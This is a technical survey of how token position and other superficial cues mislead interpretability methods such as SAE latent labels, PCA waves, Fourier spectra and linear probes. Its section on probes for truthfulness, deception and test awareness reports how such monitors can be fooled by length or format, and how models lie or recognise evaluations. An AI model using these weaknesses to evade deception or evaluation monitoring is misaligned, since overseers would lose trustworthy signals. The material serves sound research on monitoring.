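### How examples and labels hide position

When a language model labels a positional latent using the examples that activate it most strongly, the label can describe a minor influence of content and omit the main cause, position.

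Suppose a latent's activation depends only on a word's position and whether it is capitalised. The activation is 5.0 at position 20, falls by 0.2 with each step away, and is 0.1 higher for capitalised words. If 1,000 of 10,000 texts have a capitalised word at position 20, the activation there is 5.1, and the 40 strongest examples all come from those texts. Given these examples, the language model labels the latent "capitalised words", although capitalising a word changes the activation half as much as moving it by one position.

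The excerpts seldom show where in the input they came from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), GPT-4.1 received the 40 strongest examples for each latent, centred on the active token, with 32 tokens of surrounding text. An excerpt from around position 300 looks much like one from around position 900. Excerpts from near the start of the input have less text before the active token, but GPT-4.1 may interpret this as a sign of titles or opening sentences.

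A newer procedure, used in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), gives the language model the five strongest examples and five random ones, all from 64-token windows, along with the latent's layer and its effect on the output, but not the token positions. The random examples would help with the capitalised words, because most would have no capital letter. The language model can also answer that a latent is uninterpretable. This is better than a false label, but a researcher could then discard a regular positional latent as noise.

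Labels can also change with the choice of examples. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain one dense latent in layer 12, using five examples each time. When all five came from the same text, one answer was about the band Greta Van Fleet and another about a series of novels, while examples from different texts produced vague answers, such as lists of related items. This latent seems to follow the current topic rather than position, but a positional latent could be mislabeled in the same way, because five examples from one text share its subject whatever made the latent fire.

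Researchers usually score a label after generating it, but some positional artifacts would pass. In a common test, a language model reads the label and predicts which excerpts activate the latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts* used 50 activating excerpts and 50 non-activating ones. A latent that activates on the first 20 tokens of any text might be wrongly labeled "news dateline". That label could get a perfect score if the test used only news articles, because every active excerpt would come from an opening and every inactive one from further down. It would score badly on a wide mixture of texts, since recipes and computer programs would activate the latent too.

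Another test is to have a language model write new text that fits the label and then check whether the latent fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) used this test to identify two bad labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. One latent was labeled "third-person singular verbs", but text written to match the label did not activate it. The latent responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. This test is less useful for the dateline unit, because a language model asked for text with a news dateline would naturally put the dateline first, and the unit would fire.

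*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) lists other known faults of labels based on activating examples: they can be too broad, miss the intended meaning or fail to distinguish one latent from another. None of these recent studies measures how often positional latents receive content labels, so the size of the problem is unknown.

The nearest measurement concerns words rather than position. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined latents that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few words associated with each latent into text without reasoning activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents. They then found counterexamples for the remaining latents they examined, and no latent met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

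Position could mislead the same kind of search. Ma and colleagues compared texts by each latent's highest activation in each text. If the reasoning texts are longer, a latent whose activation simply rises with position will reach a higher maximum in them and look like a reasoning feature. Inserting three words would not reveal this, because it barely changes the text's length.

Gao and colleagues used a labelling method that checks for position. It cuts each example down to the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half strength or more. It then tests which of the remaining tokens matter, and adds a padding token in front to see whether the shift changes the result. This works well for a latent that fires only on the first token, because the shift moves that token to the second position.

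The method can still mislabel a latent that fires on the first 20 tokens. Suppose the example is a city name at position 10. The shortest ending that activates the latent is the city name alone, now at position 1. The padding token moves it to position 2, where the latent still fires, so the method classifies the latent as independent of position and labels it with the city. Shifting the city name by 20 tokens would have stopped the latent from firing.

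*SAGE* (2025) uses a more flexible method: a language model proposes several explanations, tests them on the autoencoder and revises them. It could try a longer shift, but only if position were one of the explanations the model proposed.

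## Do waves in a plot or spectrum show that a model uses a cycle?

Some of OPT's neurons switch on and off in bands along the text, which is visible in a plot of a single neuron. Most waves that researchers report appear only after they analyse many activations together, for example by averaging a model's activations at each position and running PCA on the averages, or by applying a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a series repeats at each period. Neither result establishes that the model represents anything cyclic, because PCA turns almost any gradual change into waves, and a Fourier spectrum can show rhythms that the model picked up from its training text.

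### How PCA makes waves

In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) mapped 401 members of the US House of Representatives by how they voted on 669 roll calls in 2005. They used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that places items so that the distances between them match their differences. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party, although political scientists usually describe such votes with a single left–right line. PCA gave a similar picture. The paper shows that horseshoes arise whenever the items have a hidden order and the data give reliable distances only between near neighbours.

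Tokens in a text also have an order. Suppose a model's average activation drifts gradually with position, so that position 50 resembles position 55 but not position 150. The beginning and end differ most, so the positions' scores on the first component run smoothly from high to low, like half of a cosine wave. The largest remaining contrast is between the middle and the two ends, so the scores on the second component form a full cosine wave.

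*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the exact result for a random walk, in which each vector equals the previous one plus a random step. In a space with very many dimensions, random steps are almost at right angles. If each step has length 1, the dot product of the vectors at positions *s* and *t* is therefore the number of steps they share, min(*s*, *t*).

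A little calculus then gives the components. Let *v*(*t*) be the score at position *t* in a window of length *L*. The scores must average to zero and satisfy

∫₀ᴸ min(s, t) v(s) ds = λ v(t) + constant

where λ measures how much variation the component captures. Differentiating once gives

∫ₜᴸ v(s) ds = λ v′(t)

The left side is zero at *t* = *L*, where nothing remains to add up, and at *t* = 0, because the scores average to zero. The curve is therefore flat at both ends. Differentiating again gives v″(t) = −v(t)/λ, the equation of a wave. The only waves that are flat at both ends are cosines with a whole number of half cycles in the window:

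vₖ(t) = cos(πkt/L), with λₖ = L²/(π²k²)

PCA of a high-dimensional random walk produces components that follow cosines, although nothing in the walk repeats. The first component completes half a cycle, the second a full cycle and the third one and a half. They account for 61, 15 and 7 per cent of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein ran PCA on a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the components matched these cosines almost exactly.

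The periods depend on the window length the researcher chooses. The second component has a period of 512 tokens in a 512-token window and 1,024 tokens in a 1,024-token window. Someone who always used 512-token windows could easily mistake the 512-token period for a property of the model.

PCA can also make waves from units that respond at slightly different places. *Demixed PCA*, a method for separating the influences on a population of neurons, comes with a warning about this in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016). Suppose every neuron has the same bell-shaped response *z*(*t*), shifted by a small amount τ that varies between neurons. Then

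z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τ z′(t)

The first component resembles the bell and the second resembles its slope, which rises and then falls like one cycle of a wave. The paper concluded that two components in its analysis of a memory experiment were probably artifacts of this kind. The neuroscientist M. Shinn named such patterns "phantom oscillations" in 2023. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's work, points out that nearly all natural data are smooth over time or space, so the problem can arise almost anywhere.

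Geneticists had already argued for years about whether waves in PCA maps are meaningful. Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his co-workers used PCA to map human genetic variation, and they interpreted gradients and waves on the maps as traces of particular migrations. But populations that live near each other tend to be genetically similar whether or not a large migration took place. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) explains that this local similarity creates periodic shapes on the maps and can obscure the signs of real migrations.

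The same curves appear when researchers track a network through training instead of through a text. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the parameters of ResNet-50, an image classifier, as it learned, and the path looked much like a random walk with some steady drift. A bend in such a path may look like a change in the network's strategy. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports such bends and treats them as meaningful only because the models' errors on unfamiliar inputs followed the same trend.

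### Horseshoes and circles

Plotting the first component against the second turns the two cosines into a curve:

(a cos(πt/L), b cos(2πt/L))

The curve starts at the top right, passes through the bottom in the middle of the window and ends at the top left. A line from the centre of the plot to the moving point turns through a total of

180° + 2 · arctan(b/a)

The first component has the most variance, so *b* cannot be larger than *a*, and the total is at most 270 degrees. It reaches 270 when the two components are equally strong. For a random walk, *b* is half of *a* and the total is about 233 degrees. A code that went once around a circle would turn through 360 degrees.

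A real cycle also produces a different set of components. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) compared the months of the year with historical years, starting from how often pairs of words occur near each other in text. For both months and years, this frequency depends mainly on the time between the two words in a pair. But the months wrap around, so that December is next to January, while the years run from 1700 to 2000 without wrapping around.

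They proved that the components for the months come in pairs, a sine and a cosine with the same period and variance, which together trace a closed loop. For the years, each component has its own frequency, slower waves have more variance, and the curve stays open. Both predictions agreed well with simple word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal activations of a large language model. The word embeddings are based only on which words occur together, so even the closed loop of months does not require a mechanism that counts in twelves.

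The waves in an open curve can still be informative. Karkada and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the year from the wave-shaped components, and adding each faster wave made the estimate more precise. A slow wave places an event in roughly the right century, and the faster ones narrow down the date. The waves are therefore not noise, but they don't show that the model treats history as cyclic.

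### Line counting in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell a horseshoe from a circle. It uses open-weight models to repeat Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model keeps track of line length.

T-Tech took 1,000 web documents without line breaks and wrapped them into lines of at most 150 characters. It labelled each token with the number of characters since the last line break, so position restarts from zero on every line. A model that keeps this count can predict where the next break should come.

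Gemma-2-9B predicted the breaks correctly 77.9 per cent of the time and Qwen3-8B 62.5 per cent, while GPT-2 models were right only 12 to 20 per cent of the time. Size does not explain the difference, because Pythia-410m scored 63.8 per cent and the much larger GPT-2 XL scored 19.7. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more, particularly how much of it was line-wrapped.

T-Tech then trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the character count. At the best layer, the probe explained 87 per cent of the variance in Gemma-2-9B, 85 per cent in Qwen3-8B, 79 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 36 per cent in GPT-2. These models contain information about position in the line, but the probes don't show whether they use it.

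The evidence for rotation comes from PCA. T-Tech averaged the activations at each character count and plotted the averages on the first two components. It measured the angle of each point, calculated how much the angle changed from one count to the next, and fitted a straight line to the angles to estimate a period. For the three stronger models the fitted period was about 155, which T-Tech notes is close to the line length. (It gives the periods in "tokens", but the counts are in characters.)

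T-Tech did not compare these curves with a horseshoe, but its published figures allow the comparison. For Llama, an average change of 1.94 degrees per step adds up to 289 degrees over the 149 steps of a line. The first four rows of the table below are calculated this way from T-Tech's figures. The other rows are calculated for ideal curves over 150 positions, with the same straight-line fit.

| Curve | Total turn | Steps in the main direction | Fitted period | R² of the fit |
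|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 289° | 99% | 154.7 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 283° | 98% | 154.2 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 262° | 80% | 155.1 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 | 271° | 58% | 177.1 | 0.89 |
| Horseshoe, equal components | 270° | 100% | about 170 | 0.99 |
| Horseshoe, random walk | 233° | 100% | about 184 | 0.98 |
| Open curve, fast-fading similarity | 286° | 100% | about 156 | 0.99 |
| One full circle | 360° | 100% | 150 | 1.00 |

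A horseshoe has no period, but fitting a period to it gives 170 or 184 and explains nearly all the variation in the angle. Any curve that bends steadily in one direction and covers most of a turn will give a period slightly longer than the window. A high R² and a period near 150 are therefore no evidence that the code would return to its starting point.

The curves for Llama and Qwen turn further than the 270 degrees of the simplest horseshoe, but that limit holds only for exact half and full cosines. The "fast-fading" row uses Karkada and colleagues' model for an open series, in which similarity falls exponentially with distance, here by a factor of about 2.7 every 7.5 characters. The first two components then bend more within the window, and the curve turns through 286 degrees without closing.

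This model can't fully describe Llama, because its first three components would account for only 28 per cent of the variance, while T-Tech measured 97 per cent. But it shows that a turn of this size can occur without a cycle.

Llama's angle also changes unevenly. The fitted period of 154.7 corresponds to 2.33 degrees per step, but the average step is 1.94 degrees, so the point moves faster in the middle of the line than near its ends. The open curves in the table have the same unevenness, whereas a point moving round a circle at constant speed would turn by the same angle at every step.

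The counting code could still be real. To place a line break, a model needs a count that rises from 0 to 149 without repeating, and PCA produces a horseshoe from almost any smooth version of that count. Wrapping the same documents at 300 characters would test for a cycle more directly. A code with a fixed period of 155 would complete almost two cycles, while a horseshoe would stretch to fit the longer line. T-Tech reports results for only one line length.

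The rotation is also much less regular in two of the models than the fitted periods suggest. In GPT-2, only 57.7 per cent of steps go in the main direction, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. This is consistent with its weak probe and poor predictions. But Gemma-2-9B reaches only 80 per cent, even though it has the best probe score and the best predictions. Evidently a model can count accurately without a clean rotation in its first two components.

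T-Tech's work with sparse autoencoders gives a better idea of what the count consists of. T-Tech ranked latents by how much their average activation varied along the line. Many of the top latents were active over only one stretch of it. One in Llama peaked about 62 characters into the line, and one in Gemma peaked at about 69. The peaks of the top 20 latents in each model covered almost the whole range from 0 to 149 characters.

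A series of overlapping bumps like this has no cycle, but PCA will produce waves from it because neighbouring counts activate similar sets of latents. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* likewise explains the ripples in its plots as the best approximation, in a few dimensions, to a code that needs many. The same explanation may apply to GPT-2's table of position vectors, where similarity rises and falls with distance even when it is measured on the full vectors, without PCA.

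The automatic labels for these latents often sounded plausible but left out their role in tracking the count, so someone who relied on them would have overlooked much of the code. Someone who relied on the PCA plot might have described the code as a rotation. T-Tech found the bumps by plotting each latent's average activation against the character count.

### Fast waves

Smoothness can produce only waves that are slow compared with the window, at least among the leading components. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) uses this to argue that patterns in a network trained on data about atomic nuclei are not phantom oscillations. According to the paper, each component of a phantom oscillation usually has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. In the network's vectors for the number of protons, however, the first two components separated even numbers from odd ones, so that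 50 was closer to 52 than to 51. Gradual change along the number line could not produce this separation.

Language models have similar fast waves in their number embeddings, the input vectors for tokens such as "37" or "512". The series here runs along the numbers from 0 to 999, not along positions in a text. A wave of period 10 means that the vectors have something in common every ten numbers. It completes 100 cycles in the series, far too many to be one of the slow waves that PCA produces, and researchers find it with a Fourier transform rather than PCA. A natural interpretation is that the model has learned to represent the last digit.

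Fu, Zhou and colleagues tested that interpretation in *Convergent Evolution* (2026). They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer models such as Mamba, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText.

They then left out the model, counted how often each number occurs in a large collection of web text, and applied the Fourier transform to the 1,000 counts. The same peaks appeared, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others, so the counts jump at 10, 20, 30 and so on. A peak at period 10 in the embeddings may therefore reflect only how common each number is.

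### A peak without usable digits

To find out whether an embedding contains the last digit in a usable form, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict it. They did the same for remainders after division by other numbers. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect result:

κ = 100 · (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Here *T* is the period. For the last digit, *T* is 10 and guessing is right 10 per cent of the time, so a score of 85 corresponds to an accuracy of 86.5 per cent.

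They trained three kinds of model on the same 10 billion tokens: a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet and an LSTM. The last two read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. All three developed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. For period 10, the probe scored 85 on the transformer and 78 on the Gated DeltaNet. On the LSTM it did no better than guessing, even though the LSTM had more power at that period than the transformer.

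The two higher scores came from models trained with a newer optimiser, Muon, while the LSTM was trained with the more common AdamW. With AdamW, the transformer still scored 72 and the Gated DeltaNet 70, so the difference in optimiser accounts for only a small part of the gap.

Fu and colleagues also proved a theorem about when such a mismatch is possible. They sorted the numbers into *T* classes by their remainder when divided by *T*, and defined Φ as the total Fourier power at period *T* and its harmonics (the shorter periods that fit a whole number of times into *T*). If Φ is zero, all classes have the same average vector and no linear probe can do better than chance. However large Φ is, though, the best linear probe can still be almost at chance.

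The proof of the second part uses embeddings with a single entry. Write each number as *n* = *r* + *mT*, where *r* is the remainder and *m* counts the complete blocks of *T* before it. For 37 and *T* = 10, *r* is 7 and *m* is 3. Then set

e(n) = A·r + B·m

The power Φ depends only on *A*, because every class contains the same values of *m* and the block term shifts all the class averages equally. *B* controls how far the members of each class spread out.

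With *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.001, the numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, those ending in 8 lie between 8 and 8.1, and a linear probe can separate all ten groups. Raising *B* to 9.5 leaves the power at period 10 exactly the same, but the numbers now lie along the line in counting order, with 37 at 35.5, 38 at 36.5, 40 at 38 and 47 at 45. The last digits therefore run from 0 to 9 repeatedly along the line. A linear probe can only cut the line into ten stretches and give each stretch one digit, so it can be right for at most 10.9 per cent of the numbers from 0 to 999.

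The example proves the theorem, but it explains visible peaks less convincingly. In this one-entry embedding, the height of the spectrum at period 10 is proportional to *A*, while the height just beside it is proportional to *B*/10. When *B* is 9.5, the peak rises only about 5 per cent above its surroundings, and when *B* is larger than 10 it becomes a dip. The total power is still there, but a reader would not notice a peak in the plot.

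The LSTM is therefore the more important evidence, since its peaks are clear and the probe still fails. Its class averages are well separated, but the vectors within each class vary far more in some directions than in others, which hides the separation. Fu and colleagues measured the ratio of the largest to the smallest spread within classes, which was 8,569 in the LSTM. Adding residual connections, so that each layer adds to its input as in a transformer, reduced the ratio to 1,048. The probe's score for period 10 then rose from chance to 39.

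### Shuffling the numbers

Fu and colleagues also changed the training data to find out where the peaks and the usable digits come from. They trained the same transformer on different versions of the text, each missing some of the information about numbers. Some versions split the text into short windows, and others restricted attention so that only a few numbers could influence one another. The "swapped" version kept each document's words but replaced its numbers with a run of numbers from elsewhere in the collection. The "redrawn" version replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping only how often each number occurs overall.

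| Training text | Probe score for period 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Numbers cannot interact | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers redrawn at random | chance |

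The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 were nearly the same in every version, including the last, where a number's neighbours gave no clue to which number it was and the model could learn only how common each number is. This is enough to produce a peak, probably because these models use the same vectors to read tokens and to score possible next tokens. A common number such as 50 needs a vector that gives it a higher score than a less common one such as 51, so the embeddings rise and fall with how common the numbers are. But how common a number is gives a probe little help in telling whether it ends in 3 or 7.

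The usable digits came from several sources. Words near a number matter, because the score fell to 28.8 when the numbers no longer belonged to their documents. Other numbers matter too, because the score rose from 45.0 to 77.2 when up to eight numbers could interact. From the spectrum alone, the researchers would have concluded that none of these changes made a difference.

Averages by position could show a rhythm in the same way. Suppose a model reads server logs in which every line has 20 tokens and begins with a date. A unit that responds to dates will have a peak at period 20 when a researcher averages its activations over many logs. Because the unit does not count tokens, the peak would disappear if the lines varied in length. Varying the lengths would test this, much as redrawing the numbers did for the embeddings.

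### When the digits are there

In large pretrained models, the last digit is usually present in a usable form. The probe scored above 99 for period 10 in all eight models that Fu and colleagues tested, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. The LSTM's failure shows that peaks alone are not enough to infer a usable digit, but it doesn't mean that the peaks in today's language models are uninformative.

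A probe can also succeed at periods where the spectrum has no prominent peak, so someone who looks only for tall peaks can miss periodic information. Fu and colleagues describe peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, but in DeepSeek-V3 the probe scored 84 for the remainder after division by 7 and 92 for division by 9. Smaller models mostly scored near chance on both.

Training on arithmetic can also produce the periods. Transformers trained only on addition developed peaks and nearly perfect probe scores for periods 2, 5 and 10 when numbers had up to nine digits and the tokenizer had to split the longer ones into groups of three. Each group of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, meaning it returns to 0 after 999, so the model has to solve a cyclic problem.

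When every number was a single token, the spectra varied with the optimiser and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. After training on addition in base 15, probes could recover the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. Training in base 16 produced neither the expected spectral peaks nor probe scores above chance.

Fu and colleagues made one comparison relevant to whether a model uses its cycles. They further trained two transformers on addition, the one trained on the original text and the one trained on randomly redrawn numbers. The first learned much faster. Usable digits may have helped, but the first model had also learned other things about numbers from ordinary text, such as which ones are close in size. To establish that a model uses these cycles to add, researchers have to change the cycles inside the model and check whether its answers change accordingly.

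## How has position misled probes and similarity measures?

Position can cause both false positives and false negatives in probes. If position happens to predict the label, a probe can score well using position alone, without detecting the property it was meant to find. A probe can also miss a property that the model represents in opposite ways at different positions, because the opposite signals cancel when a researcher trains one probe on all those positions together.

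Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones, using the activations at each statement's last token. The true statements have about 10 tokens and the false ones about 20. The last token's position equals the statement's length, so a probe that detects "later than token 15" will separate the two groups. Testing the probe on new statements from the same collection won't reveal that it detects position rather than truth, because their lengths differ in the same way.

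*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) describes a probe design that keeps position from misleading the probe. Each prompt lists 20 objects in lettered boxes, and the probe predicts the object from the activation at the box's letter. The order of the objects changes between prompts, so the probe cannot identify an object from its position in the list.

### The board in Othello-GPT

The best-known false negative comes from a model of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-tile board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT-type model on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of moves. The lists did not show the board, but the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

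Li and colleagues trained probes to classify every tile as black, white or empty, to find out whether the model kept track of the board. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4 per cent of the time, while small nonlinear networks got the error down to 1.7 per cent. They concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

The linear probes had learned little about colour. Four tiles are full at the start and each move fills one more, so about 47 per cent of tiles are empty on average over a game. A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest would be wrong about 27 per cent of the time.

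Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, traced the problem to the players taking alternate turns. Some neurons fired on every other move. One seemed to respond to a white disc on tile D1 and a black disc on E2 when the move number was odd, and to the opposite colours when it was even. The model has to predict moves for both players, and it represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move.

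A little algebra explains why this defeats a linear probe for colour. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *s* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with black as +1 and white as −1, is then

c = s · m

| Player to move | Disc belongs to | Model's code *m* | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | player to move | +1 | black |
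| Black | opponent | −1 | white |
| White | player to move | +1 | white |
| White | opponent | −1 | black |

A probe that reads +1 as black is right only when black is to move. Reading whose turn it is (*m*) along with the +1 or −1 value (*s*) does not solve the problem, because the colour is the product of *s* and *m*, and a linear probe can only add them. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, and Nanda suspects that the successful probes did this.

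Probes trained separately on odd and even moves were nearly perfect, and they pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then trained linear probes on all moves with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". The table gives the range of error rates across layers.

| Probe | Labels | Error rate |
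|---|---|---|
| Linear, from Li and colleagues | black, white, empty | 20.4–23.1% |
| Nonlinear, from Li and colleagues | black, white, empty | 1.7–11.3% |
| Linear, from Nanda and colleagues | black, white, empty | 25.0–37.8% |
| Linear, from Nanda and colleagues | mine, yours, empty | 0.4–9.1% |

The two papers report slightly different figures for the linear black-and-white probe, but both are far worse than the figure for "mine" and "yours".

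The model also uses this code. In 1,000 test positions, Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding the probe's direction to the residual stream. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the added direction and 0.10 with it. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, so their attention maps had alternating stripes.

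The nonlinear probes had already found that the model stores the board, so the original mistake was about how it does so. With linear probes alone, the researchers might have concluded that the model tracked little more than which tiles were occupied. The linear code does not seem limited to one network, since *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar results for smaller Othello models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models, including Mistral and Llama 2, also learned the layout of the board.

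Nanda also found that the residual stream vector was about 20 times as long at the first move as at any other, and therefore excluded the first five and last five moves of each game from probing.

A similar false negative could occur in conversations, where user and assistant alternate. If a model represented opinions as "agrees with the current speaker", a linear probe for the user's opinion, trained on both speakers' turns, could fail for the same reason the probe for black and white did.

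### Probe accuracy along a text

Anyone who trains a probe on a language model has to choose which tokens to use. Some researchers use the last token of the input, others use a meaningful one, such as the last token of a name, and others combine many tokens. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) points out that each choice assumes something about where the information is.

The choice of token position can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, trained linear probes at different positions in 48-token inputs to Llama-3-8B. On the same task, accuracy on new texts rose from near chance at position 1 to about 80 per cent at position 45.

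They explain the rise by assuming that a fixed matrix *A* converts the activation at each position into the activation at the position before it, whatever the text:

hₜ = A hₜ₊₁

If a linear probe with weights *w* works at position *t*, an equivalent probe then exists at position *t* + 1, because

w · hₜ = w · (A hₜ₊₁) = (Aᵀw) · hₜ₊₁

Later positions can therefore support every linear probe that earlier ones can, and perhaps more. Kowsher and Chen report that the matrix fits almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence if they used fewer texts than the vector has entries (4,096 in this model), because a matrix can then usually match even unrelated vectors.

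The causal mask offers a simpler explanation. A probe at position 45 can draw on 45 tokens, while a probe at position 1 has only the first token, whose vector in Llama is nearly the same for almost any word. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, has no causal mask, so every token can attend to the whole text. When Kowsher and Chen compared RoBERTa predictors trained at different positions within a fixed prompt, the predictors' outputs differed on average by only 18 to 28 per cent of the labels' standard deviation.

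Comparisons between positions can therefore mislead. Suppose someone probes for sentiment at the last token of restaurant reviews with 10 tokens and film reviews with 45. Later tokens have more text before them, so higher accuracy on the film reviews would not show that the model represents sentiment about films better. For the same reason, accuracy that rises over the course of one review would not show that the model gradually settles on a classification.

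How much a later position helps a probe should depend on the property being probed. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on sequences of nested brackets and probed for depth, the number of brackets still open. Depth at any token depends only on the brackets so far, so even an early position has all the information needed to compute it. A review's sentiment, by contrast, depends on the whole text, and the opening words may give no hint of it.

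A successful probe may detect a feature that matters little to the model's output. In the harder versions of the bracket task, deleting the depth direction from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy, but blocking attention to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Other interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggested that the depth signal still helps direct attention.

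Hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up, can be easiest to detect at their first token. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) used the model's output probabilities rather than probes. Detection of the first token scored close to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while detection of later tokens was only slightly better than chance.

### Probes for truthfulness, deception and test awareness

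*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them at least as well as more sophisticated methods. A hallucination probe on the last token of an answer could therefore succeed by detecting that token's position, which reflects the answer's length.

Some evidence suggests that hallucination probes can work without this cue. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the probes that worked could detect the signal before the model had written any of its answer. Answer length can't explain that result, though question length still could.

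With deception probes, the instructions seem to be a bigger problem than the choice of tokens. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens, such as the first five tokens of the response or all but the last ten. The choice of tokens explained 0.6 per cent of the variance in performance, while the system prompt, which told the model to be honest or deceptive, explained 70.6 per cent. Some of the system prompt's effect could come from its length, because instructions can differ in length as well as wording.

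*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control that used inserted responses stating no value, so whether the model was lying did not vary. Probes could still distinguish which instruction the model had received. A high score on a test that compares honest and deceptive instructions is therefore not enough to show that a probe detects lies.

*Rift* (2026) measured deception using the rank of a model's activations, roughly how many independent directions they occupy, rather than a trained probe. Rank depends on prompt length, and the prompts that told the model to lie were longer, so *Rift* also tested the effect of length. On 20 geographical facts, the measure averaged 0.160 for honest prompts and 0.238 for lies. Adding repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts until the lengths matched raised their average to 0.179, which closed about a quarter of the gap. The lie still had the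 higher value for all 20 facts.

*Rift* attributes the remaining gap to deception, but the control is weak. Identical filler tokens probably have similar activations, so they may add less to the rank than the same number of ordinary words. The instruction to play a role could also change the activations whether or not the model lies.

The clearest failure concerns test awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote typical everyday prompts in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice. A standard probe labelled 94.5 per cent of them as evaluations, while a probe trained on examples in which format and context varied independently labelled 7.2 per cent that way. The first probe had learned to detect the format, the same kind of error as when a probe relies on position.

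*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched for style, length and topic. The matching makes length an unlikely explanation for what the probe learned, although 16 pairs is a small sample.

None of these studies demonstrates that a probe for truthfulness, deception or test awareness tracked prompt length or token position. The format result shows that a superficial cue can dominate such a probe, and length could plausibly be such a cue because it often differs between conditions. This risk is untested for most such probes, and measuring it would require position-matched controls.

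### A few entries that dominate similarity

Position can also distort analyses that involve no labels or training. Researchers often compare two activation vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity depends on the sum of the products of matching entries, so one very large entry can decide the result. Two unrelated vectors of 768 entries, with typical values around 1 or −1, have a similarity close to 0. If one entry is 50 in both vectors, the similarity rises to about 0.77, although the other 767 entries are still unrelated.

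*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) documented this problem in BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). Entry 557 was the smallest in 96.6 per cent of BERT's vectors. In RoBERTa, entry 588 was always the largest, and entry 77 was usually the smallest. The paper traced these outliers to the position vectors at the input. In BERT, only the vector for the first position had the outlier, and the normalisation step seemed to spread it to every token.

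They then trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors, and only the model with them developed outliers. This is good evidence that the position vectors matter, but the model without them also learned much less. It could not use word order, and its perplexity was 354 instead of 4.3, which might be why it had no outliers.

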